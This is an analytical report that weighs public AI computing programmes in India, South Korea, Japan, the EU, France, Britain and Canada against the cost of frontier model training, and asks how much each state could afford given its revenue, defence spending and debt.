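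Sahdev objects to the programme for a different reason. He argues that computing gets cheaper without any help from India, but that nobody will produce good data in Indian languages without funding. The mission plans to spend 23 times as much on computing as on datasets. His premise about prices is doubtful in the short run, since Epoch AI found that the rental price of a chip-hour rose by about 30% in 2026. But his case for moving money towards data is strong for a programme whose main aim is language coverage, and low demand for the chips makes it stronger.

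### Chip factories and a possible successor

India can fund technology programmes larger than the IndiaAI Mission. The chip programme that the Cabinet approved in July 2026 has a budget 12 times as large, and it follows an earlier one of ₹76,000 crore. That money supports factories and chip design. Spending on the earlier programme has lagged far behind its budget because companies receive the money only after meeting certain conditions.

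A separate research fund offers ₹1 lakh crore (a trillion rupees, or $10.5 billion) over six years. It lends to private companies at low interest rates or buys shares in them, and AI is one of many eligible fields, along with energy, biotechnology and quantum computing. An Indian laboratory could in principle borrow from it. But the government cut the fund's 2025–26 budget from ₹20,000 crore to ₹3,000 crore during the year, according to Takshashila's figures.

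Plans for a bigger AI programme have circulated for some time. Outlook Business' *Explained* described a proposal to nearly double the mission to about ₹20,000 crore. In September 2026 the Hindi newspaper Jagran covered a call for the state of Punjab to get a fair share of a ₹20,000 crore "National Frontier AI and Compute Fund", with money for farming, water management and Punjabi-language models. The fund's name suggests higher ambitions than the present mission's, but ₹20,000 crore ($2.1 billion) would pay for only two final training runs, even if none of it went to research. Spread over five years, each year's share would cover about four days of Anthropic's bill. The call from Punjab also shows how quickly a national fund can attract regional claims.

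### South Korea

The Korean and Japanese figures are less certain than India's. They come from announcements and press reports from 2024 to early 2026, not final accounts, and the 2027 budgets may differ.

South Korea's government proposed about 10 trillion won for AI in 2026, roughly three times the 2025 figure. At 1,450 won to the dollar, that is $6.9 billion, or about what Anthropic spends on computing in two months. President Lee Jae-myung told parliament that 2.6 trillion won would go to helping industry, public services and households adopt AI, and 7.5 trillion to skills and infrastructure. Even if the government spent all 10 trillion won on training, it would cover a quarter to a third of a year's research compute at a leading laboratory.

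The government planned to buy 15,000 advanced GPUs in 2026, for a total of 35,000. At a rental price of $2 to $3 per GPU per hour, a year's use of all 35,000 would be worth $0.6–0.9 billion, slightly less than one final training run costs. Universities and start-ups will share the GPUs, so a national model would get only some of them.

Of the three countries, South Korea is aiming closest to the frontier. In August 2025 it chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and Upstage, to build national foundation models, and asked them to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. In January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver's model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen, and the judges wanted models that Koreans had trained from scratch.

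The plan was to lend each team about 500 advanced GPUs at first and 1,000 or more later. A thousand of Nvidia's B200 chips, running all year at 35% utilisation, would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a twentieth of the frontier example. At $3 per chip-hour, that would cost $26 million. The teams' parent companies can add chips of their own, and would need to do so to meet the 95% target.

The much larger National Growth Fund, at 150 trillion won over five years, mostly provides loans and investment. Half of the money is to come from state-guaranteed bonds and half from private investors. The government earmarked about 30 trillion won of this for AI. If half of that is also public, the state's share is 3 trillion won, or about $2 billion, a year. A company could borrow some of it for a data centre, but a laboratory that gives its model away would find it difficult to repay the loan.

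### Japan

Japan plans to provide more than ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion at ¥155 to the dollar) in public support for chips and AI by fiscal 2030. When the government announced the plan in November 2024, it described about ¥6 trillion as grants and research contracts and the rest as investment and loan guarantees.

Much of the money goes to chip factories. By late 2025 the government planned to put about ¥2.9 trillion into one company, Rapidus, which is building an advanced chip plant in Hokkaido. Some of that support predates the ¥10 trillion plan, so subtracting one figure from the other does not give the amount left for AI.

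Japan's most important commitment for training is about ¥1 trillion over five years, starting in fiscal 2026, for a domestic foundation model. Press reports in December 2025 described a new company, with SoftBank and the AI developer Preferred Networks among its backers, that would build a model of about a trillion parameters. Japan mainly wants AI that can control robots and machines, and hopes to use data from its factories that American laboratories don't have.

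Spread evenly over five years, ¥1 trillion is about $1.3 billion a year. That is nearly ten times what India has budgeted for computing and models, but only about 12 days of Anthropic's bill. It would cover a $1 billion final training run each year only if the company did almost no experiments and someone else paid its staff. If final runs took 22.6% of the money, as at MiniMax, Japan could spend about $290 million a year on them. That would pay for one run of a little over 10²⁶ operations, which is below the central estimate for GPT-4.5, released in early 2025.

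## What the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada have committed

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen promised to mobilise €200 billion ($228 billion) for AI, more than three times Japan's plan for chips and AI. The centrepiece was a set of very large computing centres called AI gigafactories. By December 2026 the EU had secured about €1 billion from its own budget for them. That sum would pay for one final training run, but the EU intends to spend it on computing time for many users over several years. Britain and Canada have promised much less, but a larger share of it is public cash.

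This section uses an exchange rate of $1.14 per euro, the rate used in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026). It assumes rates of $1.30 per pound and 72 US cents per Canadian dollar.

### From €200 billion to €1 billion

Von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a €200 billion plan, at a summit in Paris. Investors and companies pledged to set aside €150 billion of this for European AI over five years. The Commission added €50 billion, including €20 billion for gigafactories. Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects* gives the split planned in late 2025 for the gigafactory money: 17% from the Commission, 17% from member states and 66% from industry. At that split, the EU budget would have provided €3.4 billion for gigafactories, or 1.7% of the €200 billion.

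*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150*, in force since January 2026, made the 17% a legal limit. The EU may pay up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and one or more states must contribute at least as much. The consortium that builds the site pays for everything else, including all running costs. EuroHPC JU, a Luxembourg body through which the EU and 38 states buy supercomputers together, chooses the consortia.

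In January the European Commission planned to invite bids for its AI gigafactories in the first quarter of 2026. By April, tight budgets and limited access to advanced technology had put the project at risk of stalling, according to *EU’s AI ‘gigafactories’ project plagued by tech and budgetary bottlenecks* (Bertuzzi and Crofts, 2026). The call opened on 30 July. By then the plan had grown from five sites for €20 billion to seven for €30 billion, so most of the extra money pays for more sites rather than bigger ones. Von der Leyen repeated the figures to EU leaders in Dublin on 13 November, Xinhua reported. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, splits the total into up to €10 billion of EU and national funding and €20 billion of private investment.

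The €10 billion is a ceiling on what governments may buy. Slides from EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026) break down the figure. The slides were preliminary, but their totals match those in the later call.

| Public money | Each of four medium sites (€m) | Each of three large sites (€m) | All seven sites (€bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, first phase | 100 | 200 | 1 |
| EU, expansion | 400 | 800 | 4 |
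| Member states, both phases | 500 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10 |

Only the EU funding in the first row is secure. The €4 billion for expansion has to come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. Member states have yet to agree on that budget. If they refuse the expansion money, the public share falls to about €2 billion, half of it from national budgets.

National governments have been slow to commit as well. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reports that Portugal would put up to €200 million into computing time, which is the state's share of the first phase of a large site. Expanding such a site would require another €800 million from national budgets. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February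 2027 so that states could finish their budget procedures. The Commission has postponed the deadline for large sites twice, most recently to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026).

In early December 2026 no consortium had won a gigafactory contract, and the EU had not bought any gigafactory time. Under the June plan, a consortium has up to 18 months after signing to get its first machines running, and the authorities pay at the end of each quarter for the computing they have received. If EuroHPC JU signs contracts in spring 2027, the first regular payments will fall due in late 2028 or early 2029. The expansion could take another year.

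The law may also keep the public share below €10 billion. The two 17% shares add up to 34% of the cost of computing equipment, so governments would reach the ceiling only if that equipment cost about €29 billion. Computing hardware makes up about 68% of the cost of the American sites that Epoch AI tracks. At that proportion, a €30 billion programme would spend about €20 billion on hardware, and the public share would be about €7 billion. It could be higher, because the EU's definition of computing equipment is broader and includes dedicated cooling. Under EuroHPC JU's published answers to member states' questions, payments spread over several years also include an allowance for the consortium's cost of capital. At 8% interest over five years, €7 billion up front becomes nearly €9 billion in payments.

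### Seven sites, less than a gigawatt

The seven gigafactories would together cost €30 billion ($34 billion), slightly less than the $38 billion it costs to build a single one-gigawatt data centre. Divided equally, that is €4.3 billion ($4.9 billion) per site, about an eighth of the cost of the data centre.

The sites differ in size, which the average doesn't show. If public money covers a third of the cost of each site, a medium site costs €3 billion and a large one €6 billion. However, Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) says the Commission estimated that every site would cost at least €4–5 billion. Either the medium sites will need more private money, or the programme will cost more than €30 billion.

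Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the minimum sizes as 75,000 advanced chips at each medium site and 100,000 at each large one. Press reports describe these as 100,000 of the newest chips, but EuroHPC JU's slides give the figures in H100-equivalents. The difference is large because one of Nvidia's latest chips does the work of two or more H100s. The $4.9 billion budget fits the figure in H100-equivalents. At Epoch AI's price, it buys about 130 megawatts, enough for about 120,000 H100-equivalents at OpenAI's ratio of chips to power at the end of 2025.

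At their minimum size, the seven sites together would have 600,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI was using nearly three times as many at the end of 2025, and xAI, the smallest of the five developers that Epoch AI counted, had about 615,000. The first phase requires only 220,000 across all seven sites.

McNeil reports that the gigafactories would still more than double the computing power of the EU's network of 19 smaller "AI factories", public supercomputing centres that serve researchers and companies. EuroHPC JU puts the investment in those centres at €2.6 billion. The AI factories are further along than the gigafactories, but the Council's regulation describes even the most advanced of them as suited mainly to "middle-range" models.

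### Who would use the machines

Companies, universities and public bodies are supposed to use the gigafactories to train models, adapt existing ones and run finished ones. No site is reserved for training one frontier model. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) describes them as a way to train frontier models without depending on America, but under the access rules that is only one possible use.

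Governments receive computing time in proportion to what they pay, up to 34% of a site. The EU's half is free for public bodies, small and growing companies doing their own innovation, and certain EU-funded industrial research. EuroHPC JU's governing board must step in if one type of user gets far too much time relative to demand. These rules suit a shared research facility, but a laboratory trying to catch up with OpenAI would want most of one machine for months.

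As an exception, the regulation lets the EU give free computing time to European projects that develop open frontier models, and member states may add some of their own time. EuroHPC JU would choose the projects through a competition. The regulation doesn't reserve a minimum amount of time for them. The calculation below assumes that the EU and the host state give one project all of their time at a single large site. It uses the earlier example of a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations at 35% utilisation.

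| Chips available at one large site | H100-equivalents | Time to finish the run |
|---|---|---|
| Public share, first phase | 13,600 | 3 years and 4 months |
| Whole site, first phase | 40,000 | 14 months |
| Public share, full size | 34,000 | 16 months |
| Whole site, full size | 100,000 | 5½ months |

A public project could therefore complete a run of this size only after the expansion, and it would need all the public time for well over a year, leaving none for experiments. A private laboratory could rent the rest of the site, but the chip time would cost about $0.8 billion at $2 an hour.

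That laboratory might be American. Public buyers take a third of the computing, so each consortium has to find customers for the other two thirds. Open Future points out that the tender lets hyperscalers act as anchor customers (large early buyers whose contracts make a project easier to finance), and that services they run on their share may fall outside the sovereignty rules. Under the June slides, users from any OECD country, including the United States, would be eligible. Signing up Microsoft would make it easier for a consortium to borrow but would leave European developers with less computing to rent. However, the tender requires bidders that depend on a few big customers to explain how and when they will bring in more European ones.

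Open Future's more basic objection is that European developers may not want computing on this scale. India's idle chips show that demand can fall short. But India pays only when someone uses a chip, while the EU and its member states are promising to buy their share in advance. If too few researchers and companies apply, taxpayers will pay for idle machines. The authorities may resell time they don't need, which limits the loss.

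The chips will also be American. El Derecho reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help consortia get hardware. According to EuroHPC JU's slides, operators that buy American processors must comply with any limits the US government puts on their use. New restrictions could therefore apply to a gigafactory that has already installed its chips.

### The frontier AI initiative

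The EU has a separate programme that is more directly concerned with building a frontier model, though it has far less money. In October 2025 the Commission announced a Frontier AI Initiative as part of its Apply AI strategy, to bring together Europe's leading developers and researchers. The whole strategy had about €1 billion from existing EU programmes, mainly to help industries such as healthcare and manufacturing adopt AI. The Commission did not give the frontier initiative its own budget at the time.

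The initiative's most concrete product so far is a contest, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which the Commission opened in early 2026. It asks for an open model of at least 400 billion parameters that works in all the EU's official languages, and offers time on EuroHPC supercomputers. If the winner's model used every parameter for each token and learned from as much text as DeepSeek-V3, training it would take

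$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.6 \times 10^{25}\ \text{operations.}$$

That is about 7% of the frontier example. At 25% utilisation, it would need 40 million H100-hours, which would cost $80 million at $2 an hour. The German supercomputer JUPITER, which has about 24,000 chips roughly as fast as the H100, could finish in ten weeks if it did nothing else. Most large models now use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which would lower the cost considerably.

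The EU can sponsor a serious open model with machines it already has. An earlier project, OpenEuroLLM, had a total budget of €37 million for a family of multilingual models, and the EU provided a little over half. These programmes fit von der Leyen's view that Europe need not develop frontier technology itself. The gigafactories are unlikely to produce a rival to Claude or ChatGPT.

### France's €109 billion

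The figures for France here and for Mistral, Britain and Canada below come mostly from announcements and budget documents dating from 2024 to early 2026. Some plans may have changed since.

Just before the Paris summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France, very little of it French public money. The total was about the same size per head as the $500 billion Stargate project in America, a comparison Macron made himself.

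The United Arab Emirates made the largest promise, €30–50 billion for a one-gigawatt data-centre campus. The Canadian investment company Brookfield promised €20 billion, and Fluidstack, a British cloud company, planned a €10 billion site. These three foreign commitments came to €60–80 billion, or 55% to 73% of the total, nearly all of it for data centres. Several American companies promised billions more, so the full foreign share was higher. The money was not entirely private, because the Emirati investor, MGX, belongs to the state of Abu Dhabi.

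The main French public contribution was up to €10 billion that Bpifrance, the state investment bank, planned to invest in AI by 2029, or 9% of the headline figure. Bpifrance mostly buys shares and makes loans, so it expects to get the money back. The firms it supports range from chip designers to makers of office software.

If investors spend the full €109 billion they promised, France will be an important place for AI computing. At $38 billion a gigawatt, that would pay for more than three gigawatts, compared with the 1.9 that OpenAI rented at the end of 2025. The French state would gain tax revenue, construction jobs and some say over electricity and planning, but the owners would decide who uses the chips. The campus that Mistral, MGX, Bpifrance and Nvidia are planning near Paris, which should start running in 2028, may do more for French model-building. A French developer with a stake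 in the site has a better chance of getting chips there than one that has to outbid American laboratories.

The €109 billion is almost useless as a measure of what France can spend on training, but it shows that foreign investors will put money into a country with plentiful nuclear power and a willing government. That matters for a state that plans to rent computing rather than own it. Some of these investments may also count towards the EU's €200 billion, which von der Leyen announced at the same summit, so adding the two totals could count them twice.

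### Mistral

Mistral is the closest European example of a private company paying for frontier AI work. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing advanced chips. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million from banks to buy 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for a data centre near Paris. McNeil counts Mistral's Paris site among the largest AI data centres in the EU, but says the company has fallen behind OpenAI and DeepSeek.

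Each GB300 does about as much 16-bit arithmetic as two and a half H100s, so the site has the equivalent of about 35,000 H100s. It could complete the run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about 16 months if none of its capacity went to customers or experiments. Mistral's main machine alone is close in size to the public share of a full-sized gigafactory, and it will have been running for years before the first gigafactory expands.

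Mistral has said it wants 200 megawatts of computing in Europe by the end of 2027. At Epoch AI's price, that would cost $7.6 billion. In September 2026 it was planning sixfold growth, which would mean about 264 megawatts if it starts from the 44 megawatts at the Paris site. That would cost $10 billion, over 40% of the company's €21 billion ($24 billion) valuation. Mistral can lease some of the equipment and borrow against the rest, as Anthropic's suppliers do, but lenders will want to see customers first.

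Even 264 megawatts would be only about a seventh of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. European investors and banks have given Mistral enough money for a large final training run, but not for a year of research at the level of the American leaders. Chatham House notes that Mistral criticises the "religious" obsession with artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human reasoning) while promoting itself as a frontier company. The criticism may be sincere, and it is also sensible for a developer with a fraction of its rivals' computing power.

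### The United Kingdom

British programmes have smaller announced totals but more public money. The June 2025 spending review and the computing plan that followed provided more than £1 billion to enlarge the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers for AI, and up to £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. A new Sovereign AI Unit received up to £500 million to invest in British AI companies and help them get computing and data. Ministers have grouped these items into different "£2 billion" packages, so adding the packages together would count the research machines twice. The three items total about £2.25 billion, or £560 million ($730 million) a year over the four financial years to March 2030.

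The Edinburgh machine will mostly run scientific simulations. Excluding it leaves £375 million ($490 million) a year that could support model training. This is an upper limit, because universities will use much of the computing and the Sovereign AI Unit buys stakes in many kinds of companies. The £375 million is over three times India's annual funding for computing and models, and half the cost of one final training run.

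Britain has already spent £225 million on Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips about as fast as H100s. At 35% utilisation, it could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in under three weeks, but it would need more than eight years for the frontier example.

The government wants twenty times that computing power by 2030, or 420 "AI exaflops", up from 21. These figures count low-precision arithmetic at speeds that chips reach only under special conditions. The target is equivalent to about 109,000 H100s, slightly more than the minimum required for one large gigafactory. One team using the whole resource could finish the frontier example in about five months, but nothing in the plan suggests that the government will allocate it that way. The resource exists to give academics and start-ups computing they could not afford themselves.

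Chatham House judges that fully home-grown AI is unrealistic for Britain, economically or practically, even though national security might favour it. This helps explain why the government relies on private data centres and foreign partners for most computing, and spends its own money on access for researchers and on promising companies. The government also runs the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models built by others and so gives it expertise in them at a small fraction of the cost of training one.

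British funding pledges have been unreliable. In August 2024 a new government cancelled £1.3 billion of computing projects, including an earlier plan for an Edinburgh supercomputer and £500 million for the AI Research Resource, because its predecessor had announced them without providing the money. Ten months later ministers revived the Edinburgh project. A frontier laboratory could hardly survive a ten-month funding gap, because its researchers would leave and its models would fall a generation behind.

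### Canada

Canada announced C$2 billion for AI computing over five years in its 2024 budget. The strategy published that December divided the money into up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million to encourage private data centres, and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for computing time. Chatham House describes the strategy as a response to high costs and limited domestic capacity. Canada also has a legal motive, which a government paper from November 2025 explained by warning that the country's control of its data is at risk if another state claims legal power over it. American law allows this for data that American companies store abroad.

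Canada's November 2025 budget offered C$925.6 million over five years for large-scale public AI infrastructure. Of that, C$125.6 million was new, and the other C$800 million came from money the government had already set aside. This brings Canada's total to about C$2.13 billion ($1.5 billion), or roughly $300 million a year.

The clearest support for model-building is Canada's commitment of up to C$240 million ($173 million) to Cohere, a Toronto company that develops language models for businesses. The money would help Cohere buy computing power in a new Canadian data centre run by the American company CoreWeave. MiniMax spent $141 million on a year of research compute, so the full grant would cover about 15 months at that scale. Cohere sells models that firms can run on their own machines, and these customers often care more about security and price than about having the strongest model.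 Cohere can therefore stay in business without reaching the frontier, which makes Canada's plan less ambitious than South Korea's 95% target.

### The sums by year

The yearly figures below are generous because they assume governments will spend each ceiling in full. They total about $5.1 billion a year, counting the secured part of the gigafactory money only once, as part of the full plan. That is between a sixth and a quarter of what a leading laboratory spends on research compute in a year. Nearly half of the total is Bpifrance's investment in companies of all kinds, and some of that investment may overlap with France's contribution to a gigafactory.

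| Programme | Headline sum | Public part | Years | Public money a year ($m) | Share usable for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvestAI | €200bn | No full breakdown; includes the gigafactories | About 5 | – | Counted below |
| Gigafactories, full plan | €30bn | Up to €10bn | 6.5 | 1,750 | All in principle; none reserved |
| Gigafactories, secured EU money with matching | – | About €2bn | 5 | 460 | All in principle; none reserved |
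| French announcement | €109bn | Up to €10bn, as investment | 5 | 2,280 | Unknown; depends on which firms Bpifrance backs |
| UK computing and Sovereign AI Unit | £2.25bn | All | 4 | 730 | At most two thirds, shared by many users |
| Canadian computing strategy | C$2.13bn | All | 5 | 300 | 11% tied to a model developer; most of the rest shared |

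## How much a state could spend if it chose to

A year of research compute at a leading laboratory costs $20–30 billion. South Korea's government takes in roughly $500 billion a year, so it could cover this with about 5% of its revenue, and Germany could do so with 1%. No middle power has come close to committing this much, but that is more because of governments' priorities than because they lack the money.

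### Seven countries' finances

Most of the revenue, interest and debt figures below come from tables that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published in April 2026. The dollar sums are the IMF's percentages multiplied by its later estimates of 2026 GDP. Net interest is the interest a government pays minus the interest it receives.

| Country | GDP ($bn) | Government revenue ($bn) | Defence, 2024 ($bn) | Public research, approximate ($bn) | Net interest ($bn) | Gross debt (% of GDP) |
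|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 4,060 | 861 | 86 | 7 | 223 | 84 |
| South Korea | 2,246 | 535 | 48 | 24 | 2 | 46 |
| Japan | 4,342 | 1,546 | 55 | 32 | 13 | 204 |
| Germany | 5,471 | 2,621 | 89 | 50 | 55 | 65 |
| France | 3,554 | 1,862 | 65 | 21 | 78 | 118 |
| United Kingdom | 4,268 | 1,707 | 82 | 26 | 115 | 104 |
| Canada | 2,490 | 1,043 | 29 | 8 | 7 | 111 |

The defence figures come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Several governments, notably Germany's and Canada's, have raised defence spending sharply since 2024. The research figures are the roughest. They come from national budgets and official statistics for years between 2020 and 2026, leave out tax credits for companies, and could be off by a fifth or more.

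A government can also have low net interest even though its treasury pays a lot on its debt. South Korea's net interest is close to zero because its public pension fund earns interest on a huge stock of bonds, but its treasury pays more than 30 trillion won ($21 billion) in interest a year. Canada's pension assets have a similar effect. Neither government could spend its pension assets on chips without taking the money from future pensioners.

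### South Korea in full

The IMF expects South Korea's GDP per head to be $43,511 this year and $49,276 next year (박, 2026, *韓 1인당 GDP 4만3천弗 사상 최초 전망*). For 51.6 million people, this year's figure implies a GDP of about $2.25 trillion. The IMF's April tables put government revenue at 23.8% of GDP, which would be $535 billion. That figure is probably too high, because the IMF has since raised its GDP estimate a great deal and revenue may not have risen as much. In its original 2026 budget, the government expected revenue of about 675 trillion won, or $466 billion at 1,450 won to the dollar.

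A $1 billion final training run would cost South Korea 0.2% of the government's annual revenue, or about 16 hours' worth. That equals 2% of the defence budget or 4% of the public research budget. The government could find the money with little noticeable effect on other spending.

A year of research compute would cost $25 billion, or 36 trillion won, slightly more than the government spends on all research. Taking the money from existing research would mean closing nearly every public laboratory in the country. Taking it from defence would halve the military budget of a country that borders North Korea. A new tax would have to raise about $480 per resident. Value-added tax brings in around 80 trillion won a year at a rate of 10%, so covering the cost that way would mean raising the rate to about 14.5%.

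All of a leading laboratory's computing would cost South Korea $45 billion (65 trillion won) a year, roughly as much as its 2026 defence budget of about 66 trillion won.

Borrowing looks much easier. The Korea Times' *IMF lowers Korea's gov't debt forecasts on improved tax revenue prospects* (2026) reports that the IMF now expects South Korean government debt to be 46.1% of GDP this year and 51.3% in 2031. The 2031 figure is 11.8 percentage points lower than the IMF forecast in April. At this year's GDP, the difference is $265 billion, or $53 billion a year for five years. South Korea could therefore borrow the whole cost of a leading laboratory's computing until 2031 and still owe no more, as a share of GDP, than the IMF expected in April.

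South Korea's new room to spend comes from chips. The Korea Times' *IMF raises Korea's 2026 growth forecast to 3.9% on chip boom* (2026) reports that record semiconductor exports have raised company profits and tax revenue. That money may not last. In 2023, when chip sales slumped, South Korea collected about 56 trillion won less tax than it had budgeted, which is one and a half times the cost of a year of research compute. But the country has an unusual hedge, because the AI boom that makes computing expensive also raises its tax revenue. If the boom ended, the price of renting chips would probably fall along with that revenue.

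The IMF also advised South Korea in November to contain domestic demand, which is a reason to avoid most new public spending. Renting computing abroad or importing chips would add less to domestic demand than building a road or cutting taxes.

South Korea has already promised a sum of this size for something else. In November 2025, with its car exports at risk, it agreed to invest $200 billion in cash in American projects in return for lower tariffs. The investment is capped at $20 billion a year, nearly three times the roughly $7 billion the government had budgeted for AI. However, the government expects to get the money back with a profit, and it plans to draw on income from its foreign reserves rather than on taxes.

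### What the price tags would take from each country

The next table gives each cost as a percentage of state revenue, defence spending and public research spending. It uses $25 billion for a year of research compute and $45 billion for all computing at a leading laboratory.

| Country | One final run, $1bn (%) | Research compute, $25bn a year (%) | All computing, $45bn a year (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
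| India | 0.12 / 1 / 14 | 2.9 / 29 / 357 | 5.2 / 52 / 643 |
| South Korea | 0.19 / 2 / 4 | 4.7 / 52 / 104 | 8.4 / 94 / 188 |
| Japan | 0.06 / 2 / 3 | 1.6 / 45 / 78 | 2.9 / 82 / 141 |
| Germany | 0.04 / 1 / 2 | 1.0 / 28 / 50 | 1.7 / 51 / 90 |
| France | 0.05 / 2 / 5 | 1.3 / 38 / 119 | 2.4 / 69 / 214 |
| United Kingdom | 0.06 / 1 / 4 | 1.5 / 30 / 96 | 2.6 / 55 / 173 |
| Canada | 0.10 / 3 / 13 | 2.4 / 86 / 313 | 4.3 / 155 / 563 |

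All seven countries, even India, can pay for one final training run at the estimated cost of $1 billion, and could still do so if it cost twice that. For India, $1 billion is about as much as the budget of the whole five-year IndiaAI Mission and a seventh of what its governments spend on research each year.

Recent spending to hold down oil prices gives a rough test of whether a state could afford a year of research compute. Rodrigo Valdes, who heads the IMF's fiscal department, said in Xinhua's *IMF official highlights mounting global fiscal challenges* (2026) that governments had so far spent an average of about 0.5% of GDP on subsidies and tax cuts for this purpose. Governments can therefore find that much quickly for something voters care about. Half a percent of GDP is $27 billion in Germany, $20–22 billion in Japan, Britain and India, $18 billion in France and $11–12 billion in South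 Korea and Canada. If a year of research compute costs $25 billion, only Germany could afford it by this test. If it costs $20 billion, Japan, Britain and India could just about afford it too.

India passes this test because it has so many people, which is a weakness of the test. Its governments collect about $590 per resident a year, compared with over $31,000 in Germany. A year of research compute would cost more than the central government spends each year on subsidised food for some 800 million people, which is a little over ₹2 trillion, or more than $21 billion. India has enough revenue to pay for the compute, but an elected government that put it ahead of subsidised food would probably lose power.

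In the richer countries, the sacrifice would look more like an ordinary but very difficult budget fight. Britain would need about £19 billion, which is what it would raise by adding roughly 2.5 percentage points to the basic rate of income tax. Japan would need to raise its 10% consumption tax by about 1.5 points, and Canada would need to raise its 5% federal sales tax to more than 8%. France would need €22 billion, half of the €44 billion package of savings and tax rises over which its prime minister, François Bayrou, lost a confidence vote in September 2025.

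The whole computing bill of a leading laboratory would take 0.8% of GDP in Germany, about 1% in Japan, Britain and India, 1.3% in France, 1.8% in Canada and 2% in South Korea. Germany could sustain that for some years if it treated the laboratory as a national priority on the scale of rearmament. South Korea could borrow the money as long as its chip exports stay strong. For Japan and Britain, the bill would be more than half of what each spent on defence in 2024. France could pay it only by abandoning its plan to reduce the deficit, and Canada and India could not afford it in practice. A state that served few customers could avoid much of this bill.

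### What has already claimed the money

A budget's size overstates a government's freedom, because laws and past borrowing settle most of the spending before ministers meet.

Interest payments are rising almost everywhere. *Rising Sovereign Yields Raise the Fiscal Stakes* (Dabla-Norris and Valdes, 2026) reports that the average yield on ten-year G7 government bonds rose by more than a percentage point between February and September, to its highest level in nearly two decades. It attributes the rise to oil prices, inflation, high public debt, strong demand for investment and the expectation that AI will speed up growth. The AI boom therefore makes borrowing more expensive for states, as well as renting chips.

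The effect on budgets is gradual, because a government pays the new rate only when it takes on new debt or replaces an old bond. In the April tables, France's net interest rises from 2.2% of GDP in 2026 to 3.3% in 2031. At this year's GDP, that increase is $39 billion a year, more than a year of research compute costs. Japan's net interest rises from 0.3% to 1.7%, or by about $61 billion a year, and Germany's from 1.0% to 1.6%, or by about $33 billion. These forecasts predate most of this year's rise in yields. According to the IMF, inflation, growth and smaller deficits are improving Japan's debt position, while its bond yields have reached record highs. The IMF's *Fiscal Policy under Pressure* (2026) links the renewed rise in other countries' yields to the war in the Middle East.

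India's net interest payments take 5.5% of GDP, about a quarter of all government revenue. Its debt exceeds 84% of GDP, although Business Today (2026) reports that the IMF expects the ratio to stabilise or fall. According to the same report, governments around the world had some room to stabilise their debts a decade ago but now have almost none.

Ageing populations require more public spending each year. The IMF expects Britain's public health spending to grow by 0.7% of GDP between 2025 and 2030. At today's GDP that is $30 billion a year, the upper end of the price of research compute. British taxes are already rising to pay for commitments of this kind and to shrink the deficit. The IMF forecasts that government revenue will rise from 40.0% of GDP in 2026 to 42.1% in 2031, an increase worth about $90 billion a year, while spending hardly changes as a share of GDP. To fund a frontier laboratory,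 a chancellor would have to raise taxes further or cut other spending.

EU rules also limit members' deficits to 3% of GDP and their debt to 60%. A country that breaks the deficit limit can enter an "excessive deficit procedure", which requires it to improve its underlying budget balance by at least 0.5% of GDP a year. France has been in one since 2024. Half a percent of French GDP is about $18 billion, so a new bill of $25 billion a year would cancel out nearly a year and a half of the required improvement. Until 2028, governments that apply for an exemption may exceed their spending limits by up to 1.5% of GDP if the extra money goes to defence.

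Defence will also take up much of the money that governments free. In June 2025 NATO members agreed to spend 3.5% of GDP on core defence by 2035. France and Canada spent about 2% that year and Britain about 2.4%. Reaching 3.5% would cost France about $50 billion more a year at today's GDP, Britain $47 billion and Canada $37 billion. Each sum would more than cover a year of research compute. South Korea has told the United States that it will also aim for 3.5%.

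Some of the defence money might pay for AI. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026) argues that high military spending and investment in "dual-use" technology, which has civilian and military uses, could help smaller countries catch up with America and China. Bego points out that Silicon Valley grew out of Cold War defence contracts. NATO's target also includes a further 1.5% of GDP for areas such as network protection, resilience and innovation, and a government could plausibly count a data centre towards this. Germany's exemption from its borrowing limit covers spending on protecting computer systems as well as on weapons.

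However, most of this investment goes to other kinds of AI. By one of the estimates Bego cites, defence start-ups in America and Europe raised $7.7 billion from venture capitalists between January and October 2025. That was more than double the 2024 total, but less than a third of a year's spending on research compute. Much of such money goes to drones and battlefield software. An army that needs air defences this year has little reason to pay for a general-purpose language model that may be ready in three years. Bego's case is mostly about markets for particular applications, where a smaller country doesn't need to match the leaders' spending.

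### Paying in dollars

A government can raise taxes in its own currency, but most of the cost of computing comes from chips priced in dollars. This is a minor problem for Germany or Japan, but access to dollars, as well as tax revenue, limits what India can spend.

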